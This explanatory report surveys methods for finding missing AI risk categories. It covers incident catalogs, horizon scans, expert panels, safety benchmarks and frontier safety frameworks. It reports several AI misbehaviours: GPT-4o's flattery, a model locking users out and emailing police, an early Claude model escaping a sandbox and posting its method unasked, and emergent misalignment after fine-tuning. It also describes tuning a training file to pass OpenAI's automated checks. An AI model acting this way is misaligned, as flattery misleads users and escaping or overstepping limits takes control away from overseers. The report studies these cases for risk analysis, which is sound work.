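The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. With revised instructions, the best model agreed with the reviewers' final decisions at least as often as the reviewers had initially agreed with each other. But the reviewers and the model could all agree on a category that doesn't fit the incident. The initiative suggests that the model could instead score how relevant each category is. This would help reveal missing categories, because an incident with low scores on all 24 would stand out.

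Two other studies do publish the share of incidents left without a category, but neither figure shows how often an incident reveals a missing category. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of failures and vulnerabilities involving AI agents, and marks 36 of them (7 percent) as outside the scope of OWASP's top ten for agents. OWASP's list covers software agents, while the registry also includes physical systems, so most of the 36 probably involve machines such as robots or driverless cars. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children. In 112 of them (8.4 percent), the reports had too little detail to tell which kind of harm the individual child suffered, so a better list would not have helped.

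### Catalogs built from incidents

Researchers can also derive categories from the incidents themselves. For MITRE, Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, searched AIID for "chatbot" or "LLM" and found 135 incidents. They kept only the 52 in which a chatbot's output had caused harm or could have, although the MIT AI Risk Repository describes the study as an analysis of all 135. They grouped similar cases into ten categories.

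One of the ten incident categories had no counterpart among the twelve risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile. This category, "performative utterances", covers cases in which a chatbot makes a deal or commitment that its operator did not intend. It rests on a single incident, in which a chatbot agreed to sell a car for $1. Making a commitment is different from giving false information. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed an existing refund policy, whereas a chatbot that agrees to a sale may create a new obligation.

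The comparison also found that MITRE's list, in turn, lacked three of NIST's twelve areas: environmental impacts, intellectual property, and risks from suppliers and components. One reason is that Stanley and Lettie excluded incidents that were only about how companies obtained their training data. An auditor who used both lists would have a more complete set of categories than either list provides.

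In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analyzed 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC. They started with the harms in two earlier taxonomies and revised the list as they read. They describe only one of their 41 final harms, "overburdening ecosystems", as missing from the literature they reviewed. This harm occurs when AI-generated material swamps a place meant for human work. For example, several magazines closed their online submission portals because they received so many poor AI-generated submissions.

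Li and colleagues found only one new harm, perhaps partly because they started from existing taxonomies. Coders who already have a plausible category for a case have little reason to invent another. The list of causes changed more. Their starting taxonomy for causes covered engineering failures, but many incidents resulted from how people used the systems, so they added causes such as malicious use (198 incidents) and undisclosed or unwelcome use (80 incidents, including students cheating with AI).

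Jiao and colleagues likewise kept most of the broad categories from general taxonomies but needed more specific entries under them. Lists written with adults in mind lacked adequate entries for the sexualization of children, their sexual exploitation, compulsive use, and over-reliance on AI.

The MIT AI Risk Repository added the catalogs by Li and colleagues and by Stanley and Lettie in December 2025, but it did not create separate categories for floods of AI-generated submissions or chatbots' unintended commitments.

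Incidents can also show which existing categories get too little attention. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 AIID incidents with the first edition of the Repository and with the risks that developers describe in their models' documentation. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but researchers and developers both gave them relatively little attention. The study sorted all three sources into the same categories, so it could not reveal a missing category.

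Kumar and colleagues used their registry to check a benchmark instead of a catalog. The benchmark, InjecAgent, has 1,054 cases in which an attacker tries to redirect an agent with planted instructions. The registry contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which caused real harm. InjecAgent has no such cases, so an agent could pass every test and still delete its user's files unprompted.

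### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it made the model flatter and agree with users too much, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

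OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had gone through several checks before release:

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
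| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Reactions of a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result reported |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

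None of the release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI already knew about the risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behavior discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Comparing the evaluations with the company's own rules could have revealed the gap.

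The A/B test was a poor substitute for a flattery test. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its A/B tests also use these ratings as one measure of success. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the flattery then shows up as an improvement in the test.

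The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the good test results. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, which could catch a repeat of the same fault. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try a model early in some cases, and to let problems such as deception or a poor personality block a release even when it could not measure them precisely. These other changes, like deliberate exploratory testing, have a better chance than the new evaluations of catching a fault that nobody has written a test for.

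### Emotional dependence and delusion in catalogs and laws

Emotional dependence was in the catalogs before OpenAI's update. The Repository's original 23 categories included "overreliance and unsafe use", whose definition mentions emotional dependence and inappropriate relationships with AI systems. Stanley and Lettie's 2024 catalog has a category for chatbots that form emotional bonds with users. Its examples include a man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, and a user who went to prison after the companion chatbot Replika encouraged him to assassinate the Queen of England.

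Stanley and Lettie added over-reliance and addiction to MITRE's catalog based on a Reddit post about chatbot addiction. They found no example in the AIID incident database, so a catalog drawn only from that database would have left the entry out.

Delusion still has no category of its own among the 24. If a chatbot convinced a user that he had a secret mission, a coder could choose "false or misleading information" or "overreliance and unsafe use". Classifying an incident by its outcome can also obscure the cause. Jiao and colleagues classify the 2024 case of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot as loss of life. The boy's relationship with the chatbot appears only in a separate field for what went wrong, so a count by type of harm would not include this case under dependence.

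Lawmakers have addressed part of the problem. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and include rules on telling users that they are not talking to a human. Neither requires operators to test whether a chatbot flatters users or reinforces their delusions. Both laws could still score well on "overreliance and unsafe use", and an audit would then show no gap in their coverage of delusions.

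### Harms that incident records miss

Harms that build up slowly rarely appear in these databases. Li and colleagues note that both of their sources define an incident as a single event, which leaves out most gradual loss of critical thinking or human creativity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three incidents a year in the socioeconomic and environmental domain, which contains six of the Repository's 24 categories. The low count is weak evidence that these risks are small, because few of them would produce a sudden event that a journalist could report.

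Reporting is also uneven. In Kumar and colleagues' main analysis, a single website is the first source for 75 of 336 records. Without those records, the share with actual harm would rise from 24 to 31 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational cases such as deepfakes are overreported, while people conceal their unauthorized use of AI at work.

Companies know about problems that outsiders cannot see, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they have poor incentives to disclose them. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant category of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes.

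Near misses could provide earlier evidence. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect them, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Laws differ on whether near misses must be reported. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

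Waiting for a catastrophe to happen before listing it would defeat the purpose of the catalog, and a few years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the probability of none in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. A catalog maker who waited for an incident would therefore most likely leave the risk out for the whole decade.

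## Horizon scanning and expert panels

Horizon scanning is an organized search for early signs of developments that few people have recognized yet. It can cover risks that have not yet caused an incident. The best-documented scans come from nature conservation, where William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues have run one every year since 2009.

Horizon scans in conservation started because conservationists had missed an emerging issue. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that President Bush announced a biofuels program in 2006 and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, which became clear only much later. Sutherland thought they could have seen the issue coming if anyone had been looking for it.

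### How a scan works

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) describes each step of its procedure. The 26 participants were scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each submitted two to five issues, drawn from their own research or from asking other people, and together they consulted an estimated 700 people. The resulting long list had 96 issues. The organizers removed six about current changes in funding, which they considered outside the scan's scope, and merged two pairs of near-duplicates, leaving 88.

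Each participant then privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000, based on how novel each was and how much it might affect biodiversity in the next five to ten years. People tire as they work through a long list, so participants received the issues in one of three orders. The organizers converted each participant's scores to ranks, which prevents generous scorers from having more influence than harsh ones.

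This narrowed the list to 35 issues. The organizers treated an issue as too well known if more than 55 percent of participants had heard of it, although participants could argue for keeping it. Each participant then looked into four or five issues that someone else had submitted. In September 2025 the group discussed all 35 at a workshop and rescored each one after its discussion. The 15 issues with the best median ranks became the published list.

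The organizers use the median to reduce bias, because one enthusiast can change a mean. Suppose five people rank an issue 1, 30, 31, 33 and 35, and all five rank another issue 28. The first has the better mean (26 against 28) but the worse median (31 against 28), so the organizers place the second issue ahead.

However, the median can also remove the kind of issue a scan is meant to find. If five of the 26 participants understand a new danger and rank it first, but the other 21 rank it near the bottom, its median rank will also be near the bottom. The five can try to persuade the others at the workshop, but they may not succeed. Anyone using this method to look for missing risk categories should also publish the issues on which participants disagreed most.

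An issue only has to be new to the scan's intended readers. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines horizon scanning as a search for threats and opportunities that are not well recognized within a particular field. One of the 15 issues for 2026 is the biosecurity risk from mirror-image cells, which biologists were already debating. Researchers have made mirror-image versions of proteins and other biological molecules, which might lead to longer-lasting drugs. If somebody built a whole mirror-image cell, it might evade immune systems and existing antimicrobials. Nobody has yet made all the parts such a cell would need, so an incident database would have nothing to record.

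The participants brought this risk to the attention of conservationists, though they did not discover it. A scan for AI could do the same for catalog makers, who may otherwise learn of a hazard only when it appears in a broad framework. Such a scan need not cost much, as Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget of the conservation scan at £9,000.

### How the first conservation scan turned out

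Ten years after the first scan, *Ten Years On* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) judged each of the scan's 15 topics by how it had developed in the scientific literature and the news.

| Effect after ten years | Number of topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 |
| Low | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five topics with widespread effects included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Sutherland and Ockendon say almost all the topics have grown in importance, with changes in denitrifying bacteria as an exception. The table supports the slightly more modest claim that 11 of the 15 topics had at least a moderate effect.

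The review also found that, among 12 conservation organizations, the proportion working on a topic had risen for nine topics and fallen for six. At least two topics must therefore have had a moderate or widespread effect while fewer of these organizations worked on them. Either the organizations were slow to respond or attention in journals and newspapers is a poor guide to what matters in practice.

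Eleven out of 15 topics is a good result but weak evidence about the method. With so few topics, a success rate of 73 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 48 to 89 percent. Some of the reviewers had also helped to write the list they were grading, and reviewers could reasonably differ on what counts as a "moderate effect".

More seriously, the success rate has no baseline. Many environmental topics attracted more research and news coverage between 2009 and 2019, so a hastily made list might also have done well. The 2026 scan would allow a better test because the group discussed 35 issues and published only 15. In 2036, people who didn't know which issues were published could judge whether each of the 35 had become important. If 11 of the 15 published issues (73 percent) and 14 of the 20 rejected ones (70 percent) had become important, the final round of scoring would have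 added almost nothing.

The review also does not count the important topics that the scan missed. It identifies 11 listed topics that became important, but someone looking for missing categories needs to know what share of all important topics the scan listed. If 40 unfamiliar issues became important to conservation in that decade, the scan found just over a quarter of them.

*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that an earlier South African scan, in 2020, had identified before Covid-19 the risk of diseases spreading from animals to humans. But the participants had not considered how a pandemic might affect conservation itself. A catalog of risks would have had an entry for this hazard, but an audit could still have overlooked one of its main consequences.

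A warning can also look like a false alarm when the harm is prevented. In 2016 the conservation scan warned that melting sea ice might open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 banned such fishing for at least 16 years. A reviewer who counted only harms would record a failed prediction, even though the ban may have prevented a real danger. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine whether naming an issue in a scan affects what happens to it.

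Vague items have the opposite problem: they are too easy to count as successes. Another issue from 2016 was artificial superintelligence. The ten-year retrospective in the 2026 scan describes it as having developed rapidly, citing AI that identifies species, processes images and recordings, and makes maps. These changes are important for conservation, but none requires superintelligence. Sutherland and Ockendon recommend specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonizing the Atlantic, over general ones that are hard to respond to. Specific issues are also easier to check.

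### Shared assumptions among participants

A horizon scan depends on someone in the group, or someone they consult, having noticed signs of a risk. Suppose each of 26 participants has a 10 percent chance of knowing about a risk. If their knowledge is independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9²⁶, or about 6 percent. If they read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so that they amount to five independent sources, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Inviting more people with the same background would barely lower that chance.

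Evidence is mixed on how much a group's membership matters. The ten-year review by Sutherland and colleagues found little relationship between participants' expertise and the topics they chose. But the South African team thought the composition of its group had probably influenced its list, and suggested adding people from farming and industry as well as holders of indigenous and local knowledge. Both may be right, because comparing participants with one another, for example to see whether marine biologists favor marine topics, cannot reveal an assumption they all share.

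The most obvious people missing from an AI scan would be those who work with unreleased systems. Sutherland and Ockendon had particular trouble finding people who understood new technologies well, and in AI some of the people who know most also cannot speak freely about their work.

### What the UK's 2023 exercises foresaw

The UK Government published *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* in October 2023, before its AI safety summit. The paper described how tools can make AI models more autonomous, and it had a separate section on the possibility that developers would build advanced general-purpose agents. This warning came about two years before companies deployed agents widely in 2025. The MIT AI Risk Repository did not include the paper until December 2025, more than two years after its publication.

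The prediction that agents might arrive in the future was easy to get right, because it was consistent with their arriving in 2025, in 2045 or never. A forecast that could fail would need a date and a threshold, for example that by the end of 2025 a major company would sell an agent that could spend a customer's money without asking each time.

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) did more extensive work for the same summit. It consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 about the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI systems, and set out a range of scenarios for 2030. In its companion *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, GO-Science explains that its team worked quickly to be ready for the summit and may have missed some evidence or perspectives. The team also left out largely benign scenarios because most of the experts thought governments would have to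 act to manage the risks.

That choice makes sense for an exercise meant to help officials prepare. It also means nobody can use the scenarios to test whether the experts were too pessimistic, since things go mostly well in none of them.

According to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, the office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 and published it in 2025. It then produced a new set because AI capabilities, investment and adoption had grown so much and geopolitics had shifted. The five new scenarios include "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off". A wide range is useful for planning, but almost any outcome in 2030 is likely to resemble one of the five, so a match will be weak evidence that the forecast was good.

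### A panel that could not add to the list

The Delphi study that Hung and colleagues used to judge federal AI policy started from a fixed list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the Repository's 24 categories, with optional written explanations, in three monthly rounds from September to November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

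Asking a panel to rate 24 categories of risk is a good way to find out how experts rank known risks. But *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of methods for anticipating biological invasions, points out that a survey of priority issues is not in itself horizon scanning. Someone who worried about a risk outside the 24 categories could mention it in a comment but could not get the panel to rate it.

The experts rated only the categories they knew about, so each category received between 34 and 163 ratings. For severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organizations and governments took no additional measures, the experts gave AI's dangerous capabilities an average 21.5 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm,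 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the average fell to 12 percent.

The dangerous capabilities category covers eight abilities, including AI development, and the study has no separate figures for them. The panel's estimate for AI-driven AI research could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to 21.5 percent. One expert may have been thinking of weapons design and another of AI systems that build better AI systems, but the average would not show the difference.

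Saeri and colleagues recognize that their groupings may have hidden important distinctions. They kept the categories broad to limit the work for experts, who already had about 30 questions on each risk: two on severity, 14 on the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor, and 14 on economic sectors. Splitting dangerous capabilities into eight full entries would have added seven entries and about 210 questions. Asking only the two severity questions about each capability would have added 14, which seems reasonable for the category that tied for the highest average severity.

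Saeri and colleagues chose the Repository's list partly because they wanted to be confident that it represented all the risks, and they describe it as designed to be collectively exhaustive. A list compiled from published frameworks can't provide that assurance, and they note that some catastrophic scenarios do not fit neatly into any of the categories.

The experts' written comments are more revealing than their ratings. Two of the published comments mention recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better successors. One is about competition between developers and the other is about AI systems that pursue their own goals, although AI development belongs to the dangerous capabilities category. About a year later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research. Some of the panel had evidently thought about the subject before then, but their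 concern went into the scores of at least two categories other than dangerous capabilities.

Comments about agents and chatbots are also scattered across risk categories. One expert cited a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database as an example of AI pursuing its own goals. Another, writing about competition, worried that many agents making the same mistake could cause a financial crisis. A third mentioned "LLM psychosis", the delusions that some chatbot users develop, in connection with false information. Each expert fit the problem into an existing category, so the ratings don't show that any category was missing.

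The published comments were also selected, and one of the four criteria was that a comment should reflect a pattern among several experts. This is sensible for explaining the ratings, but it makes readers less likely to see a danger that only one expert noticed. A future panel could reduce this problem with little extra work by asking in the first round which serious risks do not fit any category, then having everyone rate the answers in the second and third rounds.

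Even a risk with its own category may not fit the rest of the questionnaire. AI welfare was one of the 24 categories, but the scale of harms had no place for harm to an AI system, and the lists of vulnerable actors and sectors included only people and institutions. Experts interpreted the questions differently. Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare results out of their main figures and warned readers not to treat the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. Hung and colleagues used the sector ratings for AI welfare in their main scores, so their version without the category is probably better.

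The panel may also have overestimated the dangers. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. The five-year limit lets others check the estimates in 2030, but the result may be hard to interpret.

Without additional measures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5 percent. The expected number of categories with a catastrophe is therefore at least

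18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1.

If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe in any category would be at most 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or 11 percent, and five years without one would be strong evidence that the panel was too pessimistic. But the categories overlap, so one disaster could count in several. If the catastrophes always happened together, the chance of none could be as high as 78.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated but did not ask the experts by how much. Governments may also introduce new safeguards before 2030, in which case the estimates would no longer apply.

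### Putting numbers on imagined scenarios

In the "dark speculation" proposal described earlier, Carpenter and colleagues ask underwriters to estimate the danger of a specific scenario instead of a broad category. The underwriters also track real events. The agency that wrote the scenario combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario, and repeats the process with a new one.

In one example scenario, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. To be useful for prevention, a scenario should include at least one point where a different action would have avoided the loss. Here, the system's operator might notice the request and alert the security services. An auditor could then check whether any law requires operators to watch for such requests, which is a more precise question than whether a law covers "weapons".

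Carpenter and colleagues also give a formula for what an analyst misses by not speculating. Let *λ* be the expected number of such events per year, *ξ* the average loss from one, and *π* the probability that the analyst would have thought of the risk anyway. The missed loss per year is

(1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*.

Suppose the underwriters expect a $50 billion loss once in 50 years, and the analyst has a 30 percent chance of thinking of the event (*π* = 0.3). The analyst's estimate is too low by 0.7 × 0.02 × $50 billion, or $700 million a year on average. If nearly everyone knows about the risk, *π* is close to 1 and the scenario adds little. The conservation scan excludes well-known issues for a similar reason.

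The formula's weakness is that it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the truth. If the event happens once in 500 years, the analyst is missing only $70 million a year, and the underwriters have overestimated the total loss tenfold. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for a catastrophe that has never happened can't be checked against reality. They allow for errors in the loss estimates but assume that these average to zero. That assumption may be too generous, because a vivid story could push everyone's estimates in the same direction.

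They call this problem "hyperanxiety" and consider cases where an inflated estimate leads a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology. Their main protection is to separate the writers from the underwriters. The writers can be as alarming as they like, but the underwriters have no stake in the story and can give it a probability close to zero. False alarms are more likely in the early rounds, when one inflated estimate makes up a larger share of the total. The separation does not help if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers or have read the same alarming articles.

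Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. This is convincing for finding missing categories, because an improbable scenario can still draw attention to a real hazard, but less so for estimating losses, where exaggerated scenarios could leave a regulator with a worse total than no scenarios at all. So far the argument rests on a mathematical model and the example of terrorism insurance, since nobody has tried the full process on AI.

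The method also leaves out gradual harms by design, because its model treats catastrophes as sudden jumps in losses. A scenario in which people slowly lose the ability to work without AI would not fit. Incident databases also miss gradual harms, so using the two together would not solve the problem. Horizon scanning is better suited to slow changes. The 2026 conservation scan included the drying of soils around the world and the declining penetration of light into the oceans, both of which researchers had detected from years of measurements.

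Malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system with harmful goals might deliberately choose an action that its overseers had not described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. A company or a security agency could use a private scenario to prepare, but a public catalog could not include it.

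## Open-ended red-teaming and exploratory testing

Expert panels and scenario writers can only list dangers that somebody has imagined. People who test a working AI system may also find behavior that nobody expected, but their chance of noticing it depends on what they are testing for.

Most safety tests look for a named harm. To check whether a model helps with fraud, a tester might send it 500 requests for scam emails and count how many it writes. That count would be the same if the model also did something harmful that the tester wasn't counting, so this kind of test depends on a list of known harms, just as a coverage audit does.

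In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They can still be limited to a named harm, as when a company lets them invent new tricks but asks them to look only for weapons advice. In open-ended red-teaming, they look for any harmful behavior. They might have an agent run a small office for a week and then read everything it did. If it booked the meetings correctly but also read employees' private messages to predict who would resign, the testers would have found a hazard they had no test for.

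### What 210 safety benchmarks test

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Using a scheme adapted from Wisakanto and colleagues, they sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk, meaning they explicitly monitor it, and whether people understand it, meaning someone has documented how it occurs.

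| Type of risk | Aware | Understood | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Yes | 170 (81%) | Offensive text; fixed sets of jailbreak prompts |
| Anticipated | Yes | No | 33 (16%) | New kinds of jailbreak; effects of further training on safety |
| Overlooked by safety tests | No | Yes | 5 (2%) | Failures on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | No | No | 2 (1%) | Unexpected behavior among interacting agents |

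Many of the 33 benchmarks for anticipated risks search for new ways to cause a harm that researchers have already named. The five for overlooked risks cover problems that specialists had documented but safety testers had rarely included, similar to the late categories described earlier.

The last group may be even smaller than the table shows. One of its two members is a set of tests by Ethan Perez and co-authors, which Yu and colleagues credit with discovering that models flatter users and pursue unanticipated subgoals. But theorists had predicted years earlier that AI systems might develop such subgoals, for example avoiding shutdown to finish a task, so another reviewer could reasonably have called that risk anticipated.

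Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. They searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" with terms such as "safety" or "bias", and classified the results in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to learn what kinds of benchmark exist, but it does not produce a random sample.

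The search would also have missed red-team reports that were not described as benchmarks. Benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding unnamed harms, because their designers need to know what to score. The low number for unforeseen risks is therefore weak evidence about how much open-ended testing takes place. It is much stronger evidence that a model can score well on nearly every published safety benchmark without anyone having looked for an unlisted danger.

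Two other counts support this. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use fixed data. Since 170 test for known risks, at least 16 of the other 40 must also use fixed data. And 143 of the benchmarks test a single exchange with an isolated model, so they cannot reveal faults that develop over a long conversation or spread between agents.

### Whether companies promise to look for unknown risks

AI companies could commit to open-ended testing in their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Two of them concern the search for unknown risks before a model's release.

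The first criterion measures whether the company commits to an internal process for finding risks that no catalog lists yet. To score highly, the company must also detail the testers' time, resources, access and expertise, and explain why these are adequate. The second criterion covers the same points for outside testers. Either process may look for a new type of risk or a new way a known type could arise. For example, a model that can take in much longer documents might learn a dangerous skill from a manual that a user pastes in.

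Scores range from 0 to 100 percent. The internal search makes up 70 percent of the combined score and the outside search 30 percent. A separate criterion covers the search for new risks after release.

| Company | Internal search | Outside search | Combined, before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| G42 | 10% | 0% | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 7% | 5% |
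| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A score of 10 percent means a framework barely mentions the subject. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks".

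On most subjects, a company could improve a lot by copying its competitors. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median. But the best answer on searching for unknown risks before release scores only 10 percent, so companies have no good example to copy. The scoring also gives them little reason to write one, because the two criteria for this search make up a fifth of one of four equally weighted parts, or 5 percent of the total. A perfect score on both would raise Anthropic's overall result only from 34 to 39 percent.

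Meta did best after release because its framework describes periodic workshops on new threats and lets the company add new types of risk. However, the process for adding them starts only when a model could enable a threat scenario from beginning to end, which may be too late for dangers that involve only part of a scenario.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise, which can differ from what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it because its framework doesn't mention it. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero for open-ended red-teaming before release, yet their testers made some of the discoveries described below. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

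Some of these promises used to be stronger. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI set up a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The later version that Stelling and colleagues scored has no equivalent. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it may share unredacted documents with such teams. Google DeepMind's framework once listed the evidence the company would use to monitor models after release, including misuse incidents and updated threat modeling, but version 3.0 mentions only "post-market monitoring".

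The table is partly out of date because Anthropic has replaced the May 2025 policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. Companies may also have to do more than they promise in their frameworks, since the European Union, in its code of practice, asks developers to look beyond the risks listed there.

### Surprises in tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

Open-ended testing has produced surprises. Most of the best-known ones fit in an existing catalog, but usually in a category too broad to describe what happened.

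In 2024, more than 100 outside red-teamers helped OpenAI test GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. According to the model's system card, OpenAI's public report on those tests, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one recording, it exclaims "No!" and continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI responded by adding a classifier that checks the model's speech against approved voices and blocks speech in any other voice.

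The first edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository came out in August 2024, the same month as the system card. Its fraud category covers people who use AI to impersonate somebody. The harm was therefore on the list, but with a different cause, since here nobody had tried to copy a voice. A law that punished people for cloning voices would count as covering the category but would not address a model that clones a voice by accident.

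Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that when researchers let two copies of the model talk to each other without a task, the conversations usually drifted towards gratitude, consciousness and spiritual themes. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. By then the Repository had categories for multi-agent risks and AI welfare, but it isn't clear that this behavior belongs in either, because nobody has shown that it harms anyone. It might be a harmless quirk, or an early sign that agents left to work together overnight will abandon their task.

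In other tests, researchers gave the same model access to a computer system and told it to act boldly. When it found apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing, it sometimes locked users out or emailed journalists and the police. OWASP's catalog already covers this behavior under "excessive agency", but the Repository has no equivalent category.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar case. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to break out of a restricted computing environment and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The test was for a named danger, escape, and a pass-or-fail result would have recorded only whether the model escaped. The researchers learned about the posts because they looked at what else the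 model had done.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers outside the large AI companies discovered the clearest example of an unforeseen risk. In early 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues, some of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it hostile on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for code paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the resulting model's answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion to poison an annoying husband. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of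 the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

The team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither dataset produced the effect. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause it, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley describes how the team discovered the phenomenon. They had submitted a paper on whether models can describe their own behavior, and decided to run more experiments before publishing it. One of these experiments had failed earlier because OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file. Betley removed suspicious examples, had GPT-4o rate how suspicious the rest would look to a layperson, and searched for the highest suspicion cutoff the checks would accept.

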